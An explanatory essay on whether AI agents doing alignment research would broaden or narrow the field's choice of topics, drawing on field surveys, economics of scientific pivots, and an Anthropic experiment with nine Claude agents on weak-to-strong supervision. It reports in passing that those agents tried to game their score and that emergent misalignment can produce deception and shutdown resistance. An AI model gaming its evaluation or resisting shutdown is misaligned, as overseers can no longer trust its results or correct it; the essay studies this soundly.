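# Would AI-automated alignment research loosen the hold of past human choices about what to study?

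## The question, and how alignment research is divided today

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to detect when they don't. Most people in the field experiment on existing models, mainly large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. A small minority work on definitions and proofs. Careers, training programmes and computing budgets help keep this division roughly stable. AI agents have begun to do some of this research. Because they have no careers, they might take up approaches that people have neglected, but they might also produce much more of what the field already does most.

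### Two ways of studying alignment

The *empirical machine-learning approach* is alignment research that trains, tests or inspects existing models and judges ideas by measured results. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, mostly catalogues such work. One entry covers emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small, specialised set of examples) on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave in general. Arb Research lists deception, resistance to shutdown, harmful advice and extremist sympathies among the effects, although nobody trained or rewarded those behaviours directly.

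A natural research question is what a developer could add to the fine-tuning data to stop the misbehaviour from spreading. The fairly obvious method is to fine-tune copies of a model on different mixtures of data, ask each copy the same unrelated questions, and count the harmful answers. Mixtures that produce fewer harmful answers are better, and the team can try another mixture the next day.

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents, studies a different kind of question. One example is the tiling problem, which concerns the conditions under which an agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor will pass on its original goals. Suppose the agent approves a successor only after proving that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent proof system can't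 prove this about itself in general. So the agent can approve only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own, and the systems get weaker with each generation. Theorists want a notion of trust that avoids this loss without letting bad successors through. The work involves no model to train and no score that improves from week to week. A year of it may produce a proof, a better definition, or nothing that anyone else can use.

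Much theoretical work is closer to the experiments than agent foundations is. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, aims to explain how training shapes what a model does in situations it has not met. This is a mathematical question about the same trained models that experimenters study. It matters for safety because a model can do well by the measure used in training and still act unsafely in a different setting. Agent foundations is further from the experiments because its results are supposed to hold for any sufficiently capable agent, whatever it is made of.

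A *neglected paradigm* here means a way of framing the alignment problem that few researchers pursue, whether or not the idea is any good. Agent foundations is the standard example.

### How people and papers divide

*Research allocation* means how a field's people, money and computing time are divided among approaches. People are divided very unevenly, according to Arb Research's estimates of full-time staff, which are probably the best public figures.

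| Line of work | What it involves | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs | Over 500, "in some sense" |
| Capability removal | Deleting dangerous knowledge from a model | 10–50 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proving that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how different minds arrive at shared concepts | 1–10 |
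| Tiling agents | Keeping goals intact through self-modification | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and of alignment between them | 3 |
| Agent foundations | Formal accounts of agency, optimisation and decision | No estimate; eight people named |

The review gives staff estimates for eight of its theory entries, which total between 14 and 73 people. Iterative alignment, just one kind of empirical work, has about seven times as many people as even the top of that range.

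The ratio shows which group is larger, but its size deserves little trust. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and say they specialize in almost none of the work they reviewed. Some theorists appear under several headings, so the theory total counts them more than once. The figure of 500 includes the post-training teams at most of the large AI companies (the people who turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant), and a stricter definition of alignment would exclude many of them. Other work is probably undercounted. The reviewers say they mostly capture "things you can write a paper on already", so they are most likely to miss the work that is hardest to see from outside.

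*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examines how safety research treats racial harm, but its counts also show how safety papers are divided among topics. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Of 2,182 safety papers, 72% are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or alignment training. Agent foundations has 37 papers, or 1.7%. Of the safety papers, 93.8% use automated metrics (scores that a program computes) as evidence.

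Safety papers at these conferences rose nearly fortyfold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The number of theory papers, those on agent foundations, barely changed over the same years, going from roughly six to roughly eight. Their share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because other areas grew so much.

Conference proceedings are a poor place to look for theorists, though. Silva leaves out workshops, journals and preprints, and several of the ten agent foundations outputs that Arb Research lists for 2025 are forum posts. Conference counts miss empirical work too. Silva finds only two papers in six years on control, the attempt to get useful and safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned, yet Arb Research names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those working on it.

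Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tried to work around this by adding preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which brought their safety collection to 1,780 papers. They assign each paper up to three topics, so their topic counts don't show each topic's share of the field. In an earlier study, *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues combined papers with forum posts and found several subfields growing in parallel. That study predates most of the recent growth, so it doesn't show how the field is divided now.

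All told, the exact proportions are unknown, but every recent figure has agent foundations as a very small part of the field.

### Lock-in, and two arguments about what AI agents would do to it

An uneven division of research can be reasonable. Experiments may dominate because they work, or because the systems that will need aligning closely resemble existing ones. *Lock-in* is the stronger claim that past allocation of research effort keeps shaping present allocation even where another division would now be better.

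Suppose a researcher would produce work of value *a* in their present subject and *b* in another. The *switching cost*, *c*, is what they would lose by moving, such as skills, reputation, funding and time, and for human scientists it is large enough to measure. A researcher who weighs these things sensibly moves only if *b* − *a* is greater than *c*. Part of *c* is a loss to everyone, since expertise takes years to rebuild. But lost reputation and grants are mostly private losses, and they can keep researchers where they are even when the field would gain from their moving.

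An *automated alignment researcher* (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and revises its ideas with little human help. Working examples exist. The hopeful view, which might be called the cheap-exploration argument, is that *c* is close to zero for such an agent. It has no doctorate to finish and no reputation that a failed project could damage. Moving it from interpretability to decision theory takes only a new instruction, whereas a person would need years of retraining. And because an hour of its work costs little, it is reasonable to use an afternoon of computing time on an idea with a one-in-fifty chance of success, which would be too risky a subject for a doctorate.

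The small size of the neglected paradigms strengthens this argument considerably. If three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, nine agents doing work of comparable quality would quadruple the effort. The same nine agents would add less than 2% to the effort of the 500 people in iterative alignment. A funder who wanted to loosen lock-in would not have to persuade any established researchers to change subject.

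The opposing view, here called the inheritance argument, is that switching costs were only part of the problem. An agent can be free to switch topics and still have no tendency to choose new ones, because past human choices influence it in three ways.

The text an agent learned from is one of them. A language model learns to continue text in likely ways, and later training adjusts that habit without erasing it. When asked for a promising alignment project, it is therefore likely to suggest something similar to projects people have already written up. In terms of the small model, *c* is zero for the agent, but its estimates of *a* and *b* come from the literature whose balance is in question. Running more agents may not help much either, because copies of one model share the same habits, while human researchers at least had different teachers.

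Tasks and scores are another route, perhaps the strongest. A *scored task* is a research problem with an automatic numerical measure of progress. Such tasks suit AI agents very well because they allow *hill-climbing*, which means trying one method after another and building on those that raise the score. The emergent misalignment experiment would make a good scored task, but the tiling problem would not, because nobody has a program that can distinguish a deep definition of trust from a shallow one. If people give agents the problems that come with scores, the agents will work on the empirical approach, whatever they might have done otherwise.

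Researchers also give agents *starting directions*, short hints about which kind of idea to try, so that several agents don't all do the same thing. The hints come from people who know the existing field, so even a varied list may contain only ideas close to familiar work.

On this view, matters get worse when research takes less effort. If AI agents produced ten times as many of every other kind of safety paper in Silva's count, and agent foundations stayed at 37 papers, its share would fall from 1.7% to under 0.2% even though no theorist had left the field.

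Agents have no careers, but the people who pay for the computing do, and they may want results that reviewers will recognise. This weakens the argument that agents can explore more freely. The inheritance argument has weaknesses too, since models also learn from the minority literature and changing an agent's starting direction takes only one sentence. If that sentence is enough to keep an agent working productively in unfamiliar territory, inheritance is a much weaker form of lock-in than a human career. If agents drift back to familiar methods, or do poor work once they leave them, it is a strong form. Experiments could partly settle the disagreement by measuring how widely agents' research spreads when nobody steers it, and how much steering changes that.

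### Measuring how widely research spreads

"Spread" can mean two things. *Method diversity* is how widely proposals spread across techniques within one framing of a problem. For emergent misalignment, one agent might filter the training data, another might add examples of good conduct, and a third might alter the model's internal activity while it runs. All three agents would be treating the problem as a measurable fault in a present-day model. *Paradigm diversity* is how widely research spreads across different framings of the problem. It would rise if one of those agents instead tried to work out what it means for a self-modifying agent to stay aligned.

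*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Arb Research's catalogue, describes an effort by about 15 full-time staff, associated with the company AE Studio, to find good alignment ideas that others have overlooked. It looks for empirical ideas that the staff can build and test. A programme like this, run by human researchers, could add a lot of method diversity but hardly any paradigm diversity.

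Most experiments with research agents measure only method diversity, for the practical reason that techniques are easier to sort into categories than framings are. The usual yardstick is *entropy*, a measure, in bits, of how evenly proposals are spread over categories. If $p_i$ is the fraction of proposals in category $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Empty categories add nothing to the sum. Suppose nine agents make one proposal each. If the proposals fall into nine different method families, every $p_i$ is 1/9 and the entropy is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine proposals. If eight fall into one family and one into another, the larger family contributes about 0.15 bits and the smaller about 0.35, for a total of 0.50. If all nine fall into the same family, the entropy is zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would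 produce the same entropy, which is easier to interpret. That number is nine when every proposal is in a different family and about 1.4 when eight of the nine share one.

The result depends on who draws the categories and how finely. Splitting the popular family into eight narrower ones raises the entropy from 0.50 to 3.17 bits, although the proposals are the same. Entropy also ignores quality, so nine bad ideas in nine families get the maximum score. Entropy over method families also doesn't measure variety in framings. Nine agents using unrelated techniques to reduce the same error rate would have an entropy of 3.17 bits over methods and zero over framings.

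## What it costs human scientists to change direction

The cheap-exploration argument holds only if changing subject costs human scientists a lot and much of that cost comes from things an AI agent doesn't face. Economists have measured the cost in other sciences, mostly biomedicine, and found it large. It is harder to say how much of it an agent would escape, because most of the measurements combine what scientists lack when they enter a new subject with how other people treat them there.

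### New subjects, weaker papers

Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, compared millions of papers and patents with their authors' earlier work. For papers, they looked at which journals an author cites. Write the citations to each journal as a list of numbers, $r_{\text{old}}$ for the author's previous papers and $r_{\text{new}}$ for the latest one. The size of the move, which they call a pivot, is

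$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{new}} \cdot r_{\text{old}}}{\lVert r_{\text{new}} \rVert \, \lVert r_{\text{old}} \rVert}$$

A pivot of zero means that the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as the scientist's earlier work, and a pivot of one means that it cites none of the same journals. Hill and colleagues found that about 7% of papers with the smallest pivots reached the most-cited 5% of their field and year, compared with about 2% of papers with the largest pivots. This penalty has grown over the past five decades and appears across fields and career stages.

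Changing topics is probably at least part of the cause of the drop in impact, though people whose work is going badly may also be more likely to move. To separate the two explanations, Hill and colleagues used events that researchers hadn't chosen. Some researchers had built on other people's papers that journals later retracted, which pushed them towards new topics. The impact of their work fell relative to that of similar researchers who had no such shock. COVID-19 also drew many researchers into a new subject, and those whose earlier work was furthest from it wrote less influential papers on it.

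It is less clear why changing direction has this effect. Newcomers may do worse work because they lack skill, or they may do equally good work that nobody notices because they lack colleagues in the subject. Broad knowledge would help an AI agent do good work but not get it noticed. Citations are also an awkward measure of work in neglected paradigms, because there are very few specialists to cite even a brilliant paper on agent foundations.

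### What it takes to buy a change of topic

A funder could try paying scientists to accept the penalty. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money this would take, using applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own ideas to the NIH, but the agency also issues requests for applications, which set aside money for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. The competitions Myers studied typically set aside $2–3 million each.

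Myers treats the decision to apply as a trade. Leaving out the control variables, the expected payoff to a scientist is

$$V = W(s, p, n) - C(s)$$

where *s* is the similarity between the scientist's past papers and the requested topic, *p* is the money on offer and *n* is the number of competitors the scientist expects. *W* is what the scientist expects to win and *C* is the cost of entering. Nobody can observe *V*, but the NIH's records show who applied for what. Myers had about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request, and roughly one in 1,800 led to an application. If a certain drop in similarity discourages applications as much as a certain sum of money encourages them, then that sum is the price of the move.

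Scientists need a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation away from their earlier work. A standard deviation is not very far, as Myers illustrates with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. He picks three possible next projects, one at the average distance for NIH applicants and one a standard deviation to either side. The projects, which most outsiders would consider part of the same career, are a dengue vaccine trial in rhesus monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses.

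The comparison with money changes little under different assumptions. In robustness checks that put both variables on a common scale, similarity affects the decision to apply three to nine times as much as the amount of money offered. Willingness to apply is concentrated among the scientists who are already closest to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) estimates that being in the top percentile of similarity has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

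The dollar figures are less certain. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of the 2018 draft, which gives an extra $1 million a year for a one-standard-deviation change in direction. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated that a 30% change would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grant types. Both figures are preliminary and they use different units, so only the order of magnitude seems worth keeping.

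The estimate may also reflect more than the cost of moving. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, and Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that one aim was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Scientists may have neglected a field because it is dull or intractable. If so, the method attributes their dislike of the topic to its distance from their own work, and overstates the cost of moving. Requests that originate in Congress may cause the opposite error, because disease lobbying tends to favour topics with good scientific prospects.

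Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget constraints, which comes fairly close to a lottery. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers doesn't conclude that biomedicine is stuck with the wrong topics. He finds that more productive scientists apply for targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost expected from moving specialists to new topics. But he knows of no grant meant simply to let a laboratory change its focus. If adjustment costs do trap some scientists in poor subjects, funders have hardly tried paying those costs directly.

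### Who enters a field after its star dies

Myers measured how hard it is to get scientists to take up a subject, and *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what keeps them out of one. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

The economists began with 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each scientist who died, the economists took the papers from the final five years of life on which the scientist was last author (the position biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory). They used a text-matching algorithm to find other papers on the same subjects, by any author. They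 then matched the resulting small subfields to similar ones whose elite scientists were still alive. The estimated effect of a death is the change in a subfield's output after it, minus the change over the same years in the matched subfields.

After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In their earlier working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that non-collaborators published 8.6% more on average. Much of the new work came from scientists who were new to the subfield. They drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

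The evidence for cause and effect is stronger here than in most research on science, because a scientist's death rarely has anything to do with how promising the subject is. About 41% of the deaths were sudden, and in those cases colleagues also had little chance to adjust beforehand.

Azoulay and colleagues find little sign that stars kept outsiders away by using their influence over grants or journals. They think the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to deter outsiders. One reason they give is that most of the entry follows the deaths of especially accomplished stars. But surviving colleagues do seem to act as gatekeepers, since fewer outsiders entered where the star's close collaborators held positions that let them limit access to funding or publication. Fewer also seem to have entered subfields built around a narrow set of techniques and those with tight collaboration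 networks, although the evidence there is only suggestive.

The success of these outsiders seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, since scientists who move far from their earlier work usually do worse. Selection could explain much of the difference, because people who enter a field after a death have chosen to come and presumably have something to offer. Outsiders' ideas also probably get a fairer hearing once the person most invested in the old approach has gone, which may explain some of the difference too. If so, part of the usual penalty comes from the audience and not from the newcomer's lack of skill.

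The result is weaker evidence about paradigm diversity than the paper's title suggests. According to the summary of the work by Azoulay and colleagues, the outsiders often tackled mainstream questions in the field with ideas from elsewhere, which is closer to method diversity. Azoulay and colleagues also chose to study biomedicine partly because it has worked within one settled framework for decades. Planck's own claim was about revolutions, and they point out that earlier tests found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutions.

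### Whether this carries over to alignment

All of this evidence comes from other sciences. There seems to be no comparable study of alignment researchers changing agendas, so any estimate of how much they lose by switching is a guess.

Changing direction should be easier in some ways in alignment research than in biomedicine. Myers notes that individual pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, whereas a theorist needs very little equipment and an experimenter on language models can use the same computers for another project. The field is also young, so fewer people have spent decades on one approach. But moving from training models to proving theorems about self-modifying agents is a much bigger change than moving from Zika to dengue. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics,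 where teams are very small. The findings may therefore not apply to agent foundations, which looks more like pure mathematics than like a medical school.

The field's growth matters at least as much. Silva's count of safety papers rose sharply in five years, while theory hardly grew. Most of the people behind those papers must have arrived recently, so they had no earlier investment in alignment to keep them in empirical work. Many presumably brought machine-learning skills with them, which is a kind of switching cost. But newcomers also go where there are jobs, supervisors and publishable problems, and some will have picked experiments because they think experiments work better. If alignment has lock-in, it probably comes mainly from where newcomers go, and we can learn little about that from studies of established scientists.

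### Costs in the person and costs in the institution

For the question about AI agents, it is useful to separate the difficulties of changing direction that come from the researcher, and would remain wherever they worked, from those that come from the organisations that fund and judge research.

| Cost of changing subject | Where it sits | What happens to it when an AI agent does the work |
|---|---|---|
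| Skills and background knowledge | Person | Little to relearn if the model already knows the subject; if it doesn't, the work is worse |
| Reputation | Person | The agent has none to lose, but the people who put their names to the work do |
| Attachment to a subject or style | Person | No pride or loyalty to overcome, though training leaves default choices |
| Grants | Institution | Someone still has to pay for the computing |
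| Reviewers | Institution | Same reviewers, same tastes |
| Hiring | Institution | Irrelevant to the agent, relevant to the people who supervise it |
| Accepted measures of success | Institution | Still there, and perhaps stronger, because agents work best with a clear measure |

The two groups overlap somewhat. A reputation belongs to a person but depends on other people's opinions, and the fear of challenging a star involves both the person and those opinions. Still, the obstacles in the top three rows mostly shrink when an agent does the work, while the others mostly remain.

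In the earlier small model, a researcher moves only if *b* − *a* is greater than *c*, and *c* can be split into a personal part and an institutional part. Suppose the personal part is 5 and the institutional part is 3. If the neglected subject is better by 4, a human researcher stays put, because *c* is 8. A manager deciding whether to assign an agent to the subject faces only the institutional 3, so the manager assigns one. If the subject is better by only 2, the manager doesn't. Agents would therefore open up ideas whose advantage is greater than the institutional part of *c* but not greater than the whole. How many ideas fall in that range depends on how *c* is split.

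In Myers's model, similarity affects both *C*, the cost of entering, and *W*, what the scientist expects to win. A virologist who applies for a grant in neuroscience has a lot to learn, which raises *C*, and may also lose to neuroscientists because the reviewers prefer a familiar record, which lowers *W*. Myers estimates only the combined effect. The two parts can't be separated in his data, and nobody knows how large each one is. An agent would remove much of *C*, but *W* could stay as it was where humans hand out the money. A funder therefore can't use the fourfold figure to work out how much cheaper exploration would become.

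Some evidence suggests that institutions account for a substantial part of the difficulty of changing direction. Funding agencies typically rank proposals by the simple average of reviewers' scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. Yet *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between projects and found that they systematically preferred those on which reviewers disagreed more. So the bias against unusual work may come partly from averaging the scores, and researchers may be more willing to support such work than the averages suggest. The same averaging would apply to an AI agent's proposal.

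Measures of success may have a similar effect over a longer period. In *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*, Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020) argue that citations became the dominant way to judge scientists over the last five decades, and that this moved effort towards incremental work and away from exploratory projects that are more likely to fail. Their argument rests on a simple model of how scientific ideas age, so it offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure the effect. If they are right, replacing scientists with AI while still judging the work by citations would leave much of the pressure in place.

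A company might give its agents a month of computing time. A manager with a budget to defend would decide what they work on, an engineer would turn that decision into tasks, and a senior researcher would read the results and choose which to pursue. These people's choices would shape the research even if the agents didn't care about their own careers. If the manager wants something to show at the end of the quarter, the agents will probably get problems the company already knows how to check. They would be willing to spend the month on the tiling problem, but someone would have to assign it and then find one of the few people able to judge the answer.

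AI agents might remove one institutional barrier. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders stayed away from subfields while a star scientist there was alive, apparently without anyone blocking them. An agent isn't deterred in this way, so a researcher could have it work out a challenge to a leading figure's approach before deciding whether to defend the result in public. That makes a first look less risky, though publishing the result would still expose the researcher.

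### A model has a training history too

Training leaves a language model better at some kinds of work than others and more inclined to do some than others, much as a doctorate does to a person. This is a fair objection to the table, which lists skills and attachment as obstacles to changing direction that agents mostly avoid.

AI models are far easier to redirect than human scientists. Myers's virologist needs a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a short distance, whereas a model needs only a one-sentence instruction. A model has also read widely across subjects, so it can in principle bring in another literature, as the successful outsiders did. A human scientist's career is too short to do this in five unrelated fields.

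But a prompt changes what an agent works on more reliably than how it works. An agent told to study the tiling problem might keep the framing common in recent papers and design an experiment in which one small language model decides whether to trust another. Its theoretical work may also be worse if its training data contained much more machine-learning code than the kind of mathematics the problem requires. The agent would then face something like a pivot penalty of its own, in the quality of its results rather than in lost years.

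A prompt's effect is also temporary. The scientists who won targeted grants drifted back within four to five years, and an agent returns to its defaults as soon as it starts a session without the instruction. But repeating the instruction costs almost nothing, whereas repeating the grant costs millions, so a model's history is far easier to override than a person's. Somebody still has to have a direction in mind and remember to give the instruction each time. Otherwise the agents follow their defaults, and agents left alone tend to converge on similar ideas.

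Human fields also change because scientists retire and die, and some of their replacements come from elsewhere with different training. Models may lack this source of change. Companies replace models much faster than universities replace professors, but each new model learns from largely the same literature as the last, plus what the field has added since. If agents wrote many of those additions in the dominant style, the next model would start out even more familiar with that style.

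## Nine AI agents on one alignment problem

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published an experiment that tested how narrowly AI agents explore by default and how much a short instruction can broaden their search. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine AI agents work on a single alignment problem. Each agent in one team got a different hint about where to start, while the other team got no hints. The team with hints explored more widely and scored much higher.

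### A weak teacher and a strong student

The problem is how to train a strong model when the only labels available come from a weaker one. It stands in for the difficulty people expect to face later in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small language model served as the teacher and one about eight times larger served as the student. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better.

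The teacher labels thousands of such pairs, often wrongly, and the student trains on the labels. A student that copies the teacher also learns its mistakes. But the student has already been trained on a lot of text and may have some sense of which replies are good. A better training method would draw out that knowledge and treat the teacher's labels as rough evidence.

The score is called *performance gap recovered* (PGR). If $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, $A_{\text{true}}$ is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels, and $A$ is its accuracy under the method being tested, then

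$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels would be right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of zero means the student is no more accurate than the teacher, and a PGR of one means it is as accurate as if it had been trained on correct labels.

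Anthropic picked this task because it is scored. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the work, says that the problem is unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own isolated workspace. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They had working code for several existing methods but no procedure to follow. A training run took less than two hours, so an agent could get a score for a new idea the same day.

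Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The team with hints reached 0.97 after five days and 800 cumulative agent-hours. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The two people were adjusting known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people could also have worked at most 336 hours in seven days, even without sleep. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods by their scores on the same test data that produced the 0.97. They also tried to game the score in ways the researchers had not predicted, and Anthropic disqualified the attempts it caught.

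Results on new data are a better guide to what the agents found. Their best method scored 0.94 when Wen and colleagues applied it to judging mathematical solutions. On judging computer code, it scored 0.47, about double the score of the best human-tuned method. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its production training system. The improvement was half a point, within the noise. The company's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, as does The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, but the technical account identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78. This result therefore doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would work on a commercial model, though Wen and colleagues say that agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities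 of the models and data they were found on.

### Agents with and without a starting direction

The researchers called the hints "very ambiguous and short", in a passage that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quoted in his newsletter, *Import AI 454*. One hint was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already knows without using labels. Another suggested interpretability tools, and a third suggested giving some training examples more weight. The agents then decided for themselves what to try.

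To see how widely each team explored, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families. Four of these were self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions; data filtering, which removes doubtful examples; ensembles, which combine the answers of several models; and curricula, which change the order in which the student sees the examples. The other seven were distillation, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, model internals, evolutionary methods and "other". At each step, the researchers calculated the entropy of the families the agents were working in.

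Entropy fell quickly in the team without hints, as its agents converged on a few families of methods such as self-training. The hints largely prevented this.

Anthropic reports that the team without hints still scored almost triple the human researchers' baseline of 0.23, or a little under 0.69. Agents following their defaults therefore achieved roughly three-fifths of the other team's improvement over that baseline. With nine short phrases added by people, the other team scored nearly 0.3 higher on a scale from zero to one.

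How much of that difference the hints caused is uncertain, because there was only one team of each kind. The published error bands for entropy measure variation among the agents in a team, not variation between teams of the same kind. Luck can matter a lot in this sort of work. In *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), eight research runs began from the same state with the same model, but their best scores on one task ranged from 68.3 to 100. The gaps stayed wide even after much more computing.

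The loss of variety is better supported than the exact effect on the score. Variety also fell in most of the ten runs in a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026).

Agents might converge because they copy whatever is scoring well on the forum, or because they are copies of one model and tend to start with the same ideas. An earlier trial by Wen and colleagues suggests that this shared tendency is at least part of the explanation. They had Claude generate a large pool of specific research ideas before there were any results to copy. The pool was heavily skewed towards directions such as self-training, much like the work of the team without hints. Sampling more ideas and having models check and debate them reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

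The inheritance argument predicts this preference, but that doesn't prove the preference comes from the research literature. Self-training is simple to build and often works, so a model might choose it for those reasons instead.

The ready-made ideas also did much worse than the vague hints. Besides being skewed, many of them sounded principled but failed, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time they could have redirected after the first bad results. A fixed workflow also hurt performance. These findings come from development runs, which the researchers didn't repeat at full scale, but they suggest that a useful hint starts an agent in a new direction and leaves it free to change course.

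A program, rather than a person, could in principle supply the variety. Evolutionary search, which selects and alters ideas according to their scores, can favour families of ideas that have had little attention. Wen and colleagues are sceptical of it because it uses only the final score. If training fails because of a badly chosen setting, the search may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training log, fix the setting and rerun the experiment.

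### Methods the researchers had expected to fail

The researchers report that many directions they had expected to fail worked for the agents. This is the study's best support for the argument that AI agents make it easier to explore more ideas. If experienced people had ruled out ideas that turned out to work, agents with time to spare can find things a sensible person would have skipped.

One of the agents' simpler methods, MDL Curriculum, ranks the examples by how confident the teacher was in each label, then trains the student in two stages. The student makes two passes through the more confident half, then three passes through all the examples, with smaller adjustments each time. The idea is that confident labels are more reliable, so the student learns a sound pattern before it sees the messier examples, and the smaller adjustments help it keep that pattern. The method scored 0.68,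 about three times the human baseline. It would not surprise a machine-learning researcher, but someone still had to decide it was worth trying.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93, but don't say which of these methods they had expected to fail. They also don't report any predictions written down before the agents started. Such predictions would have been much stronger evidence, because it is easy to misremember one's doubts after seeing a result.

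They do single out one method, Overlap Density, as "alien". It uses the strong model's internal activity to map the training examples so that similar ones lie close together. It then checks whether the teacher gave each example the same label as its neighbours, combines this with three other signals, and trains the student on the better half of the examples. The method scored 0.75. Its components are familiar, but a person probably wouldn't have tried this combination early on.

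The researchers use the phrase *alien science* for a possible future in which agents find ideas that humans would not have considered, and people still need some way to check them. For now, the researchers say they can understand and verify the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them. They expect this to change if agents are rewarded only for results, because a method can raise a score without anyone understanding why. One remedy they suggest is to train agents to make their work legible.

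### Whether many cheap trials can replace taste

*Research taste* means being able to tell which problems and ideas are worth pursuing before seeing the results. Wen and colleagues argue that if we judge taste only by results, it is debatable whether agents need taste or just diversity. Anthropic goes a little further and suggests that agents running many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached. Jan Leike, one of the study's authors, had similarly suggested in *Alignment is not solved* that models could try many ideas, including ones that better taste would rule out, and people could filter the findings afterwards.

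The arithmetic is encouraging if the trials are really different. Suppose each idea has a one-in-fifty chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 64% for fifty ideas and 87% for a hundred. But a hundred near-copies of one idea have only about a 2% chance between them, because they mostly succeed or fail together. The team without hints had this problem. More agents would have meant more attempts at self-training, which is no help if the best method belongs to a family that none of them enters.

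The researcher Jacob Pfau raised a related worry in a reply to *Alignment is not solved*. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different errors and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most alignment research, the same errors of judgement could affect the whole field with no independent group to notice them.

Each trial also has to use few resources. Proposing an idea usually does, but *AIM* (2026) points out that building and testing ideas takes most of the resources used in automated research. Anthropic's experiment reduced these demands by using small models and an automatic score. Trying every idea is a much less attractive substitute for taste when each test takes a month on a large model, or when only three people in the world can judge the result.

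Models' taste may be improving anyway, at least for choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model chose which experiments to run on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. *TasteVal* measured how much computing time the model needed to match the best human expert on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Opus 4.5, slightly older than the Opus 4.6 used in Anthropic's experiment, was only 0.14 times as efficient on four of the tasks, meaning it needed about seven times the expert's computing time. If Opus 4.6 was anywhere near that level, volume probably did make up for weak taste in April.

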